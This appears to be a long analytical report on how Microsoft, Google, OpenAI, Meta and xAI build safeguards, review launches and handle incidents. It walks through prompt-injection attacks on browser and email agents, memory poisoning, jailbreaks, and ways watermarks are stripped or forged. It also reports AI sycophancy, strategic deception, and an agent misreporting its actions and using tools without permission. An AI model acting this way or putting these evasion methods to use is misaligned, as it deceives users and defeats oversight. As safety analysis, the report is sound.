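Classifiers can check the user's request, the model's output or both. Checking the request is cheaper because the company doesn't pay to generate an image it will then block, but checking the output catches harmful results of innocent requests. Both checks take time and block some harmless material. In an informal test of a later Microsoft image model, MAI-Image-2.5, Nate's Image Model Arena reported that the filters rejected a 1950s school dance, a 1980s roller disco and two advertisements with people eating burgers. One reviewer's test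 cannot establish how often filters block harmless requests, but it gives examples of what customers encounter.

Grounding means having the model base its answer on reliable sources, which reduces invented and outdated facts. Copilot Health shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. A good source doesn't help if the model has misinterpreted the problem, so users also have to answer follow-up questions about details such as how long a symptom has lasted before they get an answer. Grounding in web pages also creates a security risk, because any page the model reads could contain a prompt injection.

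Age protections apply stricter rules to children or keep them out altogether. Microsoft first opened Copilot Health only to selected adults in the United States. Such rules depend on knowing a user's age. Children can easily lie about their birth date, while checking identity documents requires adults to give up some privacy. Age checks can also fail. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page from the UK's online safety regulator, reports that in some circumstances accounts on the social network X could reach pornography without proving their age. X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it.

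Limits on permissions reduce the damage when other safeguards fail. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can access only what its user can access. It therefore cannot open a colleague's private mailbox, but when a finance director uses it, it has access to everything the director does. Tighter limits would protect more files, but the agent could complete fewer tasks.

Requiring human approval can stop an agent just before it does something irreversible, but each approval request uses up some of the user's attention. Someone who has approved 40 harmless emails in a day may not read the next one, even if it has the salary list attached. Companies therefore have to save approval requests for the few actions that matter.

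### Microsoft's image models

Microsoft added safeguards gradually to MAI-Image-1, which it launched in autumn 2025, and tested the results. The developers focused on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They filtered the training data and then went through five steps.

| What the team tested | What it found | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| The raw model, without outside safeguards | Some harmful pictures, especially from jailbreaks: prompts that use coded or odd wording to get around a model's training | Switched on filters for prompts and pictures |
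| The model with filters | Good results overall, with gaps in unusual cases | Looked for more of these cases |
| The filtered model on Microsoft's own adversarial prompts | A small group of doubtful pictures, mostly mild or ambiguous | Added more detectors |
| The improved filters on a public benchmark | More blocked pictures; the remaining cases were highly ambiguous | Turned to child safety |
| Child safety in particular | Children could appear in pictures although the user had not asked for them | Made the filters more sensitive and accepted more false blocks |

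The child-safety problem came from prompts like "people jumping on a trampoline". There is no reference to children for a prompt filter to catch, but the model may well draw them. Microsoft adjusted the filters' threshold to reduce how often children appeared in images and the chance of showing them in worrying situations.

A stricter threshold can catch more harmful pictures but also block more harmless ones. Suppose people request a million pictures a day, of which 100 would be harmful. Tightening the threshold raises the share of harmful pictures the filter catches from 90% to 98%, and the share of harmless pictures it blocks from 1% to 6%. Harmful pictures that get through fall from ten a day to two, while false blocks rise from about 10,000 to 60,000. Many people would accept 50,000 extra false blocks a day if the eight additional pictures stopped were sexual pictures of children, but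 few would if they were gory cartoons.

MAI-Image-2 followed in spring 2026 with the same basic filters. One of the doubtful pictures in Microsoft's manual review showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft reports that the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, but does not give the number of attempts.

Other documents give just as few safety figures. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) reports that the red team attacked the model in eight categories of harm, before and after the developers added mitigations, and that the number of findings "decreased significantly". By contrast, the card gives scores with margins of error for how much people liked the model's pictures, such as 1186 ± 14 for cartoons, anime and fantasy.

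In September, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) described safety as "broadly consistent with the prior model version". The earlier version's card, *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), describes the red teaming but gives no results. An overall failure rate would give attackers little help, though Microsoft may not want to reveal which categories are weakest.

### Google's safeguards for an agent in Chrome

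An agent needs protection at every step, because any web page it reads could change what it does next. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for the agent in its browser. If a user asks the agent to buy a blue T-shirt, a fake customer review on the shop's page could contain hidden instructions to open the user's webmail and send a password-reset link to a stranger. Four safeguards could stop this attack.

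1. **Injection detection.** A classifier checks every page the agent sees. If it recognises the review as an attack, it prevents actions based on it. Google acknowledges that the classifier cannot catch everything.
2. **Limits on sites.** A separate check decides which websites are relevant to the task. Buying a T-shirt does not require webmail, so the agent should not get access to it. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google's initial version tracked only the second list.
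3. **A veto.** A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but never the web page, so the fake review cannot address it directly. If it rejects an action, the main model has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
4. **User confirmation.** Chrome asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password or visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks. The agent should also pause before it sends a message or pays for something.

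Chrome also restricts the web addresses that the model can generate. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent to visit an address that ends in the user's account number, then read the number from the website's records.

Some of these checks are ordinary programs. For example, Chrome compares sites with a fixed list of sensitive ones, and hidden text cannot stop it from doing so. Other checks rely on models, which can assess content incorrectly.

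A subtler attack could get past most of the design. If the fake review leads the agent to choose a £60 shirt as the best blue one, the agent stays on a permitted site and does what the user seems to want. The critic cannot see the review that changed the agent's choice. The user's best chance of catching this is to notice the price at the checkout. Google Cloud is therefore too confident when it writes that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, "the Critic vetoes the action instantly".

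Parker expects the limits to cause some unnecessary friction, which Google plans to reduce as it learns how people use the agent. Whenever engineers change the system, Google measures how often automated attacks succeed, but Parker does not give the rates. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

### How much protection extra layers add

Google and Microsoft both layer their safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses. This works less well when the safeguards make the same mistakes. Suppose a prompt filter and a picture filter each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the picture filter misses 5% of the requests that the prompt filter let through, so 0.25% of all harmful requests get past both. If it instead misses half of the requests that the prompt filter let through, 2.5% get past both.

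| Share of the prompt filter's misses that the picture filter also misses | Harmful requests that get past both | Number per million harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 20% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| 100% | 5% | 50,000 |

In the last row, the picture filter adds no protection, although it would look as good as the prompt filter if the team tested each alone.

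Filters tend to share errors when they were trained on similar examples or use the same evidence. Two text filters trained mostly on English may both miss a request in Yoruba slang. A text filter and an image filter make a better pair, as the trampoline prompt shows. In Chrome, the critic and the main model receive different information, but Google built both with Gemini, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

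A team can measure how often two filters miss the same harmful requests by collecting the ones that the first filter missed and running the second on them. Microsoft's account of the image models and Google's account of the Chrome agent do not include such figures, so it is hard to judge how much the extra layers help.

Adding filters also increases false blocks. If two filters each reject 2% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they reject almost 4%. Independent errors help the filters catch more harm, but they also cause more refusals of harmless requests.

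### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI and available on X, had far weaker protection. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give it a photo of a real person and, with a few words, have it digitally undress that person. Some of the victims were children (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated from 29 December to 9 January. It estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

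The totals are uncertain. CCDH used AI to help classify the pictures, and according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it did not look at the prompts or original photos, or establish whether people had consented. The figure for children implies only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by about a fifth either way. Vergnolle treats 23,000 as a minimum, which the method does not justify. Even the lower estimates indicate abuse on an enormous scale.

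Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Grok's image tool apparently had no safeguards against making intimate images, unlike OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. It also cites reports that introducing a "spicy mode" caused the surge.

Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. None of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. Ordinary requests had been enough to produce harmful output, although Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected.

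X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that the measures applied only where such images are illegal. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. The separate Grok app could reportedly still edit pictures to undress people. Reuters later found that Grok made sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

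X seems to have blocked some routes to the tool while leaving others open. A safeguard in the model, or an output filter shared by every product, would have covered both the social network and the app. Microsoft's layered approach looks much better, but its public evidence has a gap on the same kind of misuse. MAI-Image-2.5 added photo editing in June 2026, five months after the scandal, and its model card does not mention testing whether users could undress someone in an uploaded photo.

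Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But UK law mainly covers content that users share with one another or find through search. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

The European Commission opened a case on 26 January, and an official said X's changes had not convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*). Neither regulator had reached a decision by early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

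### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Companies mark AI-generated content so that others can recognise it, because an otherwise harmless picture can cause harm when somebody passes it off as real. Microsoft combines provenance metadata with watermarks.

Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that can state which tool made the picture and when. Microsoft uses C2PA, an industry standard for such records. The tool calculates a short digital fingerprint of the picture and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can verify the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the picture or the record. But the record is easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites strip metadata from uploaded pictures.

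A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simple version, the generator follows a secret random pattern to brighten or darken each pixel by one step on a scale of 256, which is too small a change to see. To check for the watermark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies each result by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and averages the products.

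In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. With a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the average will usually fall within about 0.05 of zero. In a marked picture it will be close to 1, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Cropping the picture to 10,000 pixels increases the usual chance variation to 0.5, and roughly one unmarked picture in 40 would then score as high as a marked one. Modern systems use neural networks to make watermarks sturdier, but heavy editing can still destroy them.

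Neither method can prove that an unmarked picture is genuine, because a fraudster can use a generator that adds no marks. Someone who learns to imitate a watermark could also add it to a real photo, for example to make evidence of a bribe look fake.

Marking the pictures would have done little for the people whose photos Grok altered. Grok's account posted many of them, so viewers already knew where they came from, and a picture can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it is real. A mark could help later, if the picture turns up on another website and the victim has to convince an employer that it is fake.

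## Deciding whether and how to launch

Safeguards reduce a risk but do not remove it, so somebody has to judge before a launch whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The work has five steps, although companies divide it up differently.

1. **Sort the launch by risk.** A new colour scheme for a chatbot should not have to wait for the specialists who examine a health assistant.
2. **Assemble the evidence.** The product team collects its test results, red-team findings, safeguards and known gaps.
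3. **Review the evidence.** People who did not build the product check whether the tests cover the risks that the team identified earlier.
4. **Judge the residual risk.** Reviewers estimate how often harm will still happen, how bad it will be and how many people it could reach.
5. **Decide.** They approve the launch, attach conditions, delay it or refuse it, and record their reasons.

The fourth step depends heavily on the size of the launch. The hypothetical email agent obeyed 0.8% of the attacks in its test. If 10,000 users together receive four attacks a day, that means about 12 leaks a year. With a million users attacked at the same rate, it means about 1,200. A developer could therefore approve a trial but reject a general release on the same test result.

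| Decision | When it makes sense | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The residual risk is acceptable at full scale | Every customer gets the agent |
| Approve with conditions | The risk is acceptable only within limits | 10,000 adults get it, and they must approve any email to a new recipient |
| Delay | A fix or a missing piece of evidence is within reach | The team adds a filter and repeats the test with 5,000 attacks |
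| Refuse | No available safeguard reduces the risk enough | The company drops automatic replies and offers only drafts |

At Google, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves models. Applications are too numerous for one forum, so Google sends them through its launch software, central expert risk reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. At Microsoft's release stage, product and assessment teams "validate" that staff have dealt with the risks, but Microsoft names no person or forum that gives final approval.

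### Microsoft's routing questions and sensitive uses

Microsoft's software sorts launches by employees' answers to a few factual questions. Factual questions suit this purpose because hopeful product managers can easily underestimate a product's risk but are less likely to be wrong about what it does. Useful questions might be whether the product can send messages, whether it remembers users between sessions and whether children can use it.

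Some launches also need a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft requires one when a foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

- **Legal status or life opportunities:** the system could have a consequential effect on them, as when it decides who gets priority for healthcare.
- **Physical or psychological injury:** the system could contribute to significant injury. Microsoft's example is a system that gives safety alerts in a factory.
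- **Human rights:** the system could restrict or undermine them, as cameras with computer vision in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

The criteria cover misuse as well as a product's stated purpose. A tool that summarises CVs does little harm by itself, for example, but an employer could use the summaries to reject applicants. Microsoft also learns early from the reviews when a law may class a product as high-risk, and it is trying to combine its own criteria and the legal categories into one scheme.

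Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, or about 48 a week, and handled about 450 Sensitive Use cases, or about nine a week. Of the Sensitive Use cases involving systems built for particular customers, about a fifth were for healthcare and life sciences and a tenth for financial services.

Microsoft is inconsistent about how many reviews concerned agents. In two places it reports that more than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases concerned them, which would be at least 135 cases. In a third place it applies the 30% to the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, which would be about 750. Both could be true, but the Sensitive Use figure is safer because Microsoft specifies that it counted agents that operate a computer, other agentic products, and autonomy in office software.

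### Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health

Microsoft sent Copilot Cowork, its agent for office tasks, to a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. Such capabilities are not one of the three criteria for review, and Microsoft does not explain which of them Cowork met. It may have met one because it could be misused at work. For example, a manager could ask an agent with access to everyone's emails to rank the staff, and somebody could lose their job as a result. Cowork refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, such as race.

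The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified three groups of risks: jailbreaks and prompt injection, harmful content, and mistakes in carrying out tasks. The product team then tested how well Cowork resisted attacks, stuck to its task and based its work on relevant content. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" without a number or a comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk remained when the team asked to launch.

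Cowork treats outside material with caution, warns the user about suspected prompt injections and labels its output as AI-assisted. Its main protection is to ask before it sends or changes anything, but it does not ask if the user gave permission in the original instructions. A user who receives 60 emails and writes "answer everyone who emailed me today" has approved 60 replies before anyone has seen them, and one of those emails could contain an attack. The exception makes the agent much more useful, but it removes the check when the agent is handling the most outside text.

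Microsoft's consumer products receive more than 50 million health questions a day, so even a small share of bad answers would affect many people. The Sensitive Use review of Copilot Health identified two main risks: answers not based on credible sources, and answers that miss something the user did not mention. The team adopted published criteria from the US National Academy of Medicine for judging health sources to address the first risk, and added follow-up questions to address the second.

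Both products reached the public in phases. Cowork spent more than two months in early access before its general release. Microsoft opened Copilot Health in May to selected adults in the United States because it had done its pre-release user research with that group. This was a good reason to limit the launch, since Microsoft had learned little about how a 15-year-old or a patient in another health system would use the service.

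Cowork's first users were probably less typical. Companies that volunteer for early access tend to have keen staff and attentive IT departments, and they may catch mistakes that an ordinary office would miss.

### What a phased release can reveal

A phased release limits the damage from an undiscovered fault and gives the company a chance to find it. Microsoft uses the method widely. It offered MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, to selected customers before opening a public preview in August 2026. The teams behind a sales and support agent on Microsoft's website compare versions of the agent on real visitors. They can pause or reverse a change, and they halt deployment if the agent misses its quality targets.

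Small releases are better at limiting damage than at finding rare faults. If the email agent goes to 10,000 people for a month, the company should expect about one leak but has a 38% chance of seeing none, even though the fault would cause 1,200 leaks a year among a million users. After three months, the chance of seeing none falls to about 6% if somebody notices each leak.

The trial may also attract fewer attacks than the full product, because fraudsters have more to gain from studying an agent with a million users than one with 10,000. A trial with few incidents is therefore decent evidence that the agent avoids ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence that it can withstand attackers. A company that treats the trial as a test needs to decide beforehand how long it must last and what result would stop the expansion. Companies that don't decide this in advance tend to start the second phase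 on the date in the marketing plan.

### How Google argued that Gemini 3 was safe to release

Google published its reasons for releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which makes this one of the few launch decisions that outsiders can examine in detail. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers only severe risks. In it, Google reported that the model reached none of the Critical Capability Levels and judged it acceptable to deploy for that reason.

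| Risk | Main evidence | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and sometimes usable information, but little that was new or detailed enough for attackers with low to medium resources | Level not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 newer and more realistic ones from start to finish | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
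| Harmful manipulation | No significant increase in its power to change beliefs or behaviour compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Level not reached |
| Automating AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 on some tasks, but well below the alert threshold overall | Level not reached |
| Undermining human control (exploratory) | Passed 3 of 11 tests of awareness of its situation and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | Level not reached |

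This kind of argument rests on the model's inability to do harm, so it depends on whether the tests would have detected that ability. The judgement is closest for cyber, where earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Google gave the models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution. It also counted two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved by unintended shortcuts, because its experts concluded that the model could probably have solved them properly. These choices all made the model look more dangerous, and a safety test should err in that direction.

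The 13 newer challenges, which Google used to show that the model was still below the critical level, are less convincing. Even if they were a random sample of realistic attacks, failing all 13 would be consistent with a model that could solve about a fifth of such attacks. They also test whether the model can complete a whole attack alone, while Google's critical level concerns how much it helps an attacker. A criminal who can manage most of an attack needs help with the hard parts, which the 12 older challenges tested individually. Google's specialists considered all the results before deciding, and the company kept its cyber safeguards in place. Still, a sceptical reviewer could have refused to rule out the critical level from the same results.

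Google's conclusion on weapons depends partly on a change in its rules. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Google then revised its framework to focus on the extra harm a model would cause in the real world. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it scored significantly higher than its predecessors on a set of biology questions. The new measure may well be better. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved trained users time but gave less-trained users minimal and sometimes negative help. But when a company changes the threshold between two models, it should also show how the new model would have scored under the old threshold.

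Google tested for manipulation in a study of 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot about a topic, and others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and in willingness to donate money or sign a petition. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' effects. A study of this size could miss a modest difference.

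The most awkward finding came from external evaluators, who reported that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google accepted that this could affect users in rare situations when the model worked as an agent, but argued that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth. This argument is sound for the purposes of the framework, which is about severe harm. Whether Google should sell an agent that sometimes deceives its users is still an open question for its ordinary product reviews.

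Under Google's April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind must repeat the full assessment for a new version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for release. It may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the residual risk. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must add a safety case.

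The exemption for minor versions saves effort, and it makes sense for risks that depend on a model's capabilities, such as weapons or hacking. But a model can become more harmful without becoming more capable, as OpenAI discovered in 2025.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them were asking about their marriages, their medication or whether to leave their jobs.

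OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the review. The update had gone through several checks, with these results:

- **Automated evaluations** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations**, which could block a launch, focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.
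- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each model before launch, were less happy. Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' unease, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

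The user trial was a poor check because OpenAI judged it partly by the same kind of user rating that had helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The model had learned to win approval, so it also did well in the trial. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI believes that other changes, including to memory, may also have contributed, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

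An expert's unease should not always block a launch. Testers must often dislike something about a new version, and OpenAI does not report how many of their past worries came to nothing. But waiting a week for a friendlier chatbot would have done little harm, so OpenAI had a better option than ignoring the testers. It could have held the update for a few days, asked them for the conversations that bothered them, and turned those into a test.

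OpenAI responded quickly after launch. It monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept the earlier version ready, but the rollback could not undo the effects of advice that people had already taken.

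OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behavioural issues, such as deception, unreliability and personality problems, could block a release on their own. The company committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned voluntary early trials for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

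Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the failure was not limited to the review. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for its models have a section against sycophancy, and found it concerning that the company had trained and released a model with such different goals. His criticism is fair. One easy remedy is for launch reviewers to check that at least one test covers each of the company's written rules for how its model should behave.

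### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a launch over the kind of safety concern it had set aside in 2025. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

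*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal two reasons for scrapping the release. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more inclined to continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

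An agent that only overstepped its instructions, or only exaggerated what it had done, might have been released with conditions, because the company can restrict an agent's tools and users can check its work. The two faults are much worse together. If an agent deletes a folder it had no permission to touch and then reports that it only tidied the files, the user has no reason to look for the damage, and the company may not hear of it either. That is a good argument for refusing the launch instead of starting with a small group.

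The decision is fairly strong evidence that testers at OpenAI can stop a valuable product, since the launch was days or weeks away. But it is only one case, and it came after a summer of incidents with escaped agents, when another embarrassment would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI said it would instead work on improving the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

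Gemini 3 Pro is a useful comparison, although the two models differ in age and ability. Google's outside testers also found deception, and Google launched the model. In its published case, Google considered whether the model could cause severe harm, whereas OpenAI considered whether its model was reliable enough for ordinary use and whether it was worse than the previous one. Comparing a model with the previous one is easy because the company already has results for the old model. But if that were the only test, a company could keep releasing models that deceive users at a steady rate.

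### Meta's plan to automate risk reviews

Launch reviews take time, and companies that make thousands of changes a year want to speed them up. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These covered changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp generally, including AI features. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users, and they considered whether it might violate privacy, harm children or help spread false and toxic content.

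Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited those decisions, and that human experts would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents NPR obtained showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, warned that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that such self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

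Microsoft's and Meta's routing systems both start with a questionnaire and assign requirements automatically. Microsoft describes its software as choosing the route to review, while Meta's gives the decision in most cases. Both systems rely on the product team's answers, which will be wrong if the team misunderstands its own feature.

Meta has a reasonable case for automating routine assessments. A tired reviewer reading 40 similar forms may be less consistent than software, and human approval guarantees little, since people approved Meta's rules that let chatbots flirt with children. Automation can also free experts for harder cases. If software handles 9,000 of 10,000 assessments a year, the same staff can give each of the remaining 1,000 ten times as much attention.

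Automation doesn't give experts more time if the company also cuts the staff. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was eliminating jobs in its risk organisation as automated systems took over their work. Some cuts may be sensible if routine cases need fewer people, but they make it harder to argue that the purpose of automation was to give experts more time.

Random audits are the obvious way to check the automated decisions. If 1% of the 9,000 automated approvals were serious mistakes, there would be 90 a year. Reviewers who examined 300 randomly chosen approvals would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would need to examine the products themselves, because a wrong answer on a questionnaire can look correct.

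## Monitoring use and responding to incidents after launch

After launch, a company can see what people ask and how the system responds, so it no longer has to rely on invented conversations. Because its staff were monitoring use, OpenAI noticed within days that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users.

Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to monitor use after launch. It draws on usage logs, feedback it requests from users, social media, and tips from trusted partners, though each of these sources misses some problems.

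| Signal | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Errors, sudden changes in use, an agent that contacts unfamiliar websites | Harm away from the screen, such as a patient who follows bad advice |
| User reports | Answers that misled, frightened or offended someone | Mistakes the user didn't notice, and harm the user wanted |
| Patterns across accounts | Groups of accounts that run the same scam | One person acting alone |
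| Outside researchers' findings | Flaws that take skill to find | Problems that bring the finder no credit or money |
| Social media and other companies | Misuse that spreads on another platform | Anything that stays private |

Microsoft has added logging requirements for AI to its process for building secure software. Its security team has built a system that searches the logs of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, for prompt injection, memory poisoning and jailbreaks spread over several messages. It covers both live activity and old records.

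Old records matter because some attacks look harmless when they happen. Microsoft researchers found that "summarize with AI" buttons on websites can carry hidden instructions for the user's assistant to favour certain products in future. Someone who clicks one may get a good summary, and the problem appears only weeks later, when the assistant keeps recommending the same savings account. Investigators then need the record of the original click.

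### From a signal to a fix

Suppose the email agent from the earlier examples now has a million users, and one of them complains that it gave a customer the wrong bank account number.

1. **Detect.** The complaint arrives through the feedback button, among several thousand others that day.
2. **Sort.** The employee on duty checks whether the report is plausible, new and potentially severe. She gives it top priority although only one user has complained, because stolen money is hard to recover.
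3. **Investigate.** The logs show that the agent had stored the number three weeks earlier from a stranger's email. Engineers find the same email in 40 mailboxes. In seven of them, the agent remembered the number.
4. **Contain.** Staff stop all the agents from quoting payment details from memory, delete the false number and warn the seven users. They do this before they know why the agent trusted the email.
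5. **Fix.** Engineers change the agent so that it stores payment details only when the user confirms them.
6. **Feed the lesson back.** The team adds the email and 200 variations to the tests that every new version must pass. It also raises the likelihood of corrupted memory, which it had rated low before launch.

The investigation works only because the logs recorded where each memory came from. If engineers had left that out to save storage, they would know the number was false but not which other users had it. The last step is the easiest to skip because nobody complains once the fault is gone.

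An incident playbook sets out in advance who does what. In 2025 Microsoft formalised playbooks on 13 topics for its security response centre, product teams and lawyers, and its staff practise them in drills. Lawyers have to be involved early, partly because some laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

### Microsoft's incident figures for 2025

Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 of them, or about 5%, became full AI safety or security cases. Common subjects included malicious use, command injection, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Reports of prompt injection grew notably for agents that write code, and more researchers hid instructions in audio, images and QR codes.

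The 5% is hard to interpret because Microsoft does not make clear whether the 11,000 submissions include reports of flaws in ordinary software, which the centre also handles. If they do, the share of AI reports that became cases was higher.

Microsoft also published a breakdown of the cases by impact.

| Classification | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No vulnerability found | 28.0% |
| Leaked information | 21.3% |
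| AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Spoofing (posing as another person or system) | 7.8% |
| No harm to safety | 7.4% |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining access rights that one should not have) | 5.6% |
| Remote code execution (running one's own program on someone else's computer) | 5.0% |
| Microsoft could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% |
| Five smaller categories | 7.4% |

About 40% of the cases were not vulnerabilities, were not safety harms or could not be reproduced. Investigating them takes a lot of specialist time, but a centre that never investigated a false lead would probably miss real problems. Microsoft attributes the 28% to continuing uncertainty about which problems its Bug Bar covers. Some reporters may also have understood the scope but thought it too narrow.

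In reports to a security centre, familiar security problems such as leaked information and excess access far outnumbered AI-derived harm. An incident team therefore needs ordinary security engineers as well as people who understand chatbots. But the people who report to a security centre are often professionals. A mother whose son got dangerous diet advice is more likely to press a feedback button or tell a newspaper, so the figures may miss cases like hers.

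### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft's report gives some detail on the flaw that let Copilot open files without leaving an entry in a customer's audit log. Business customers of Microsoft 365 use this log to see who opened which file, investigate leaks and prove that they have protected personal data.

Microsoft does not name the outside researchers who found the flaw, but its description matches one that Zack Korman reported in July 2025. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* identifies him as chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman says he found the flaw by chance while testing his company's software. He later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity, another security company, had found and disclosed it a year earlier.

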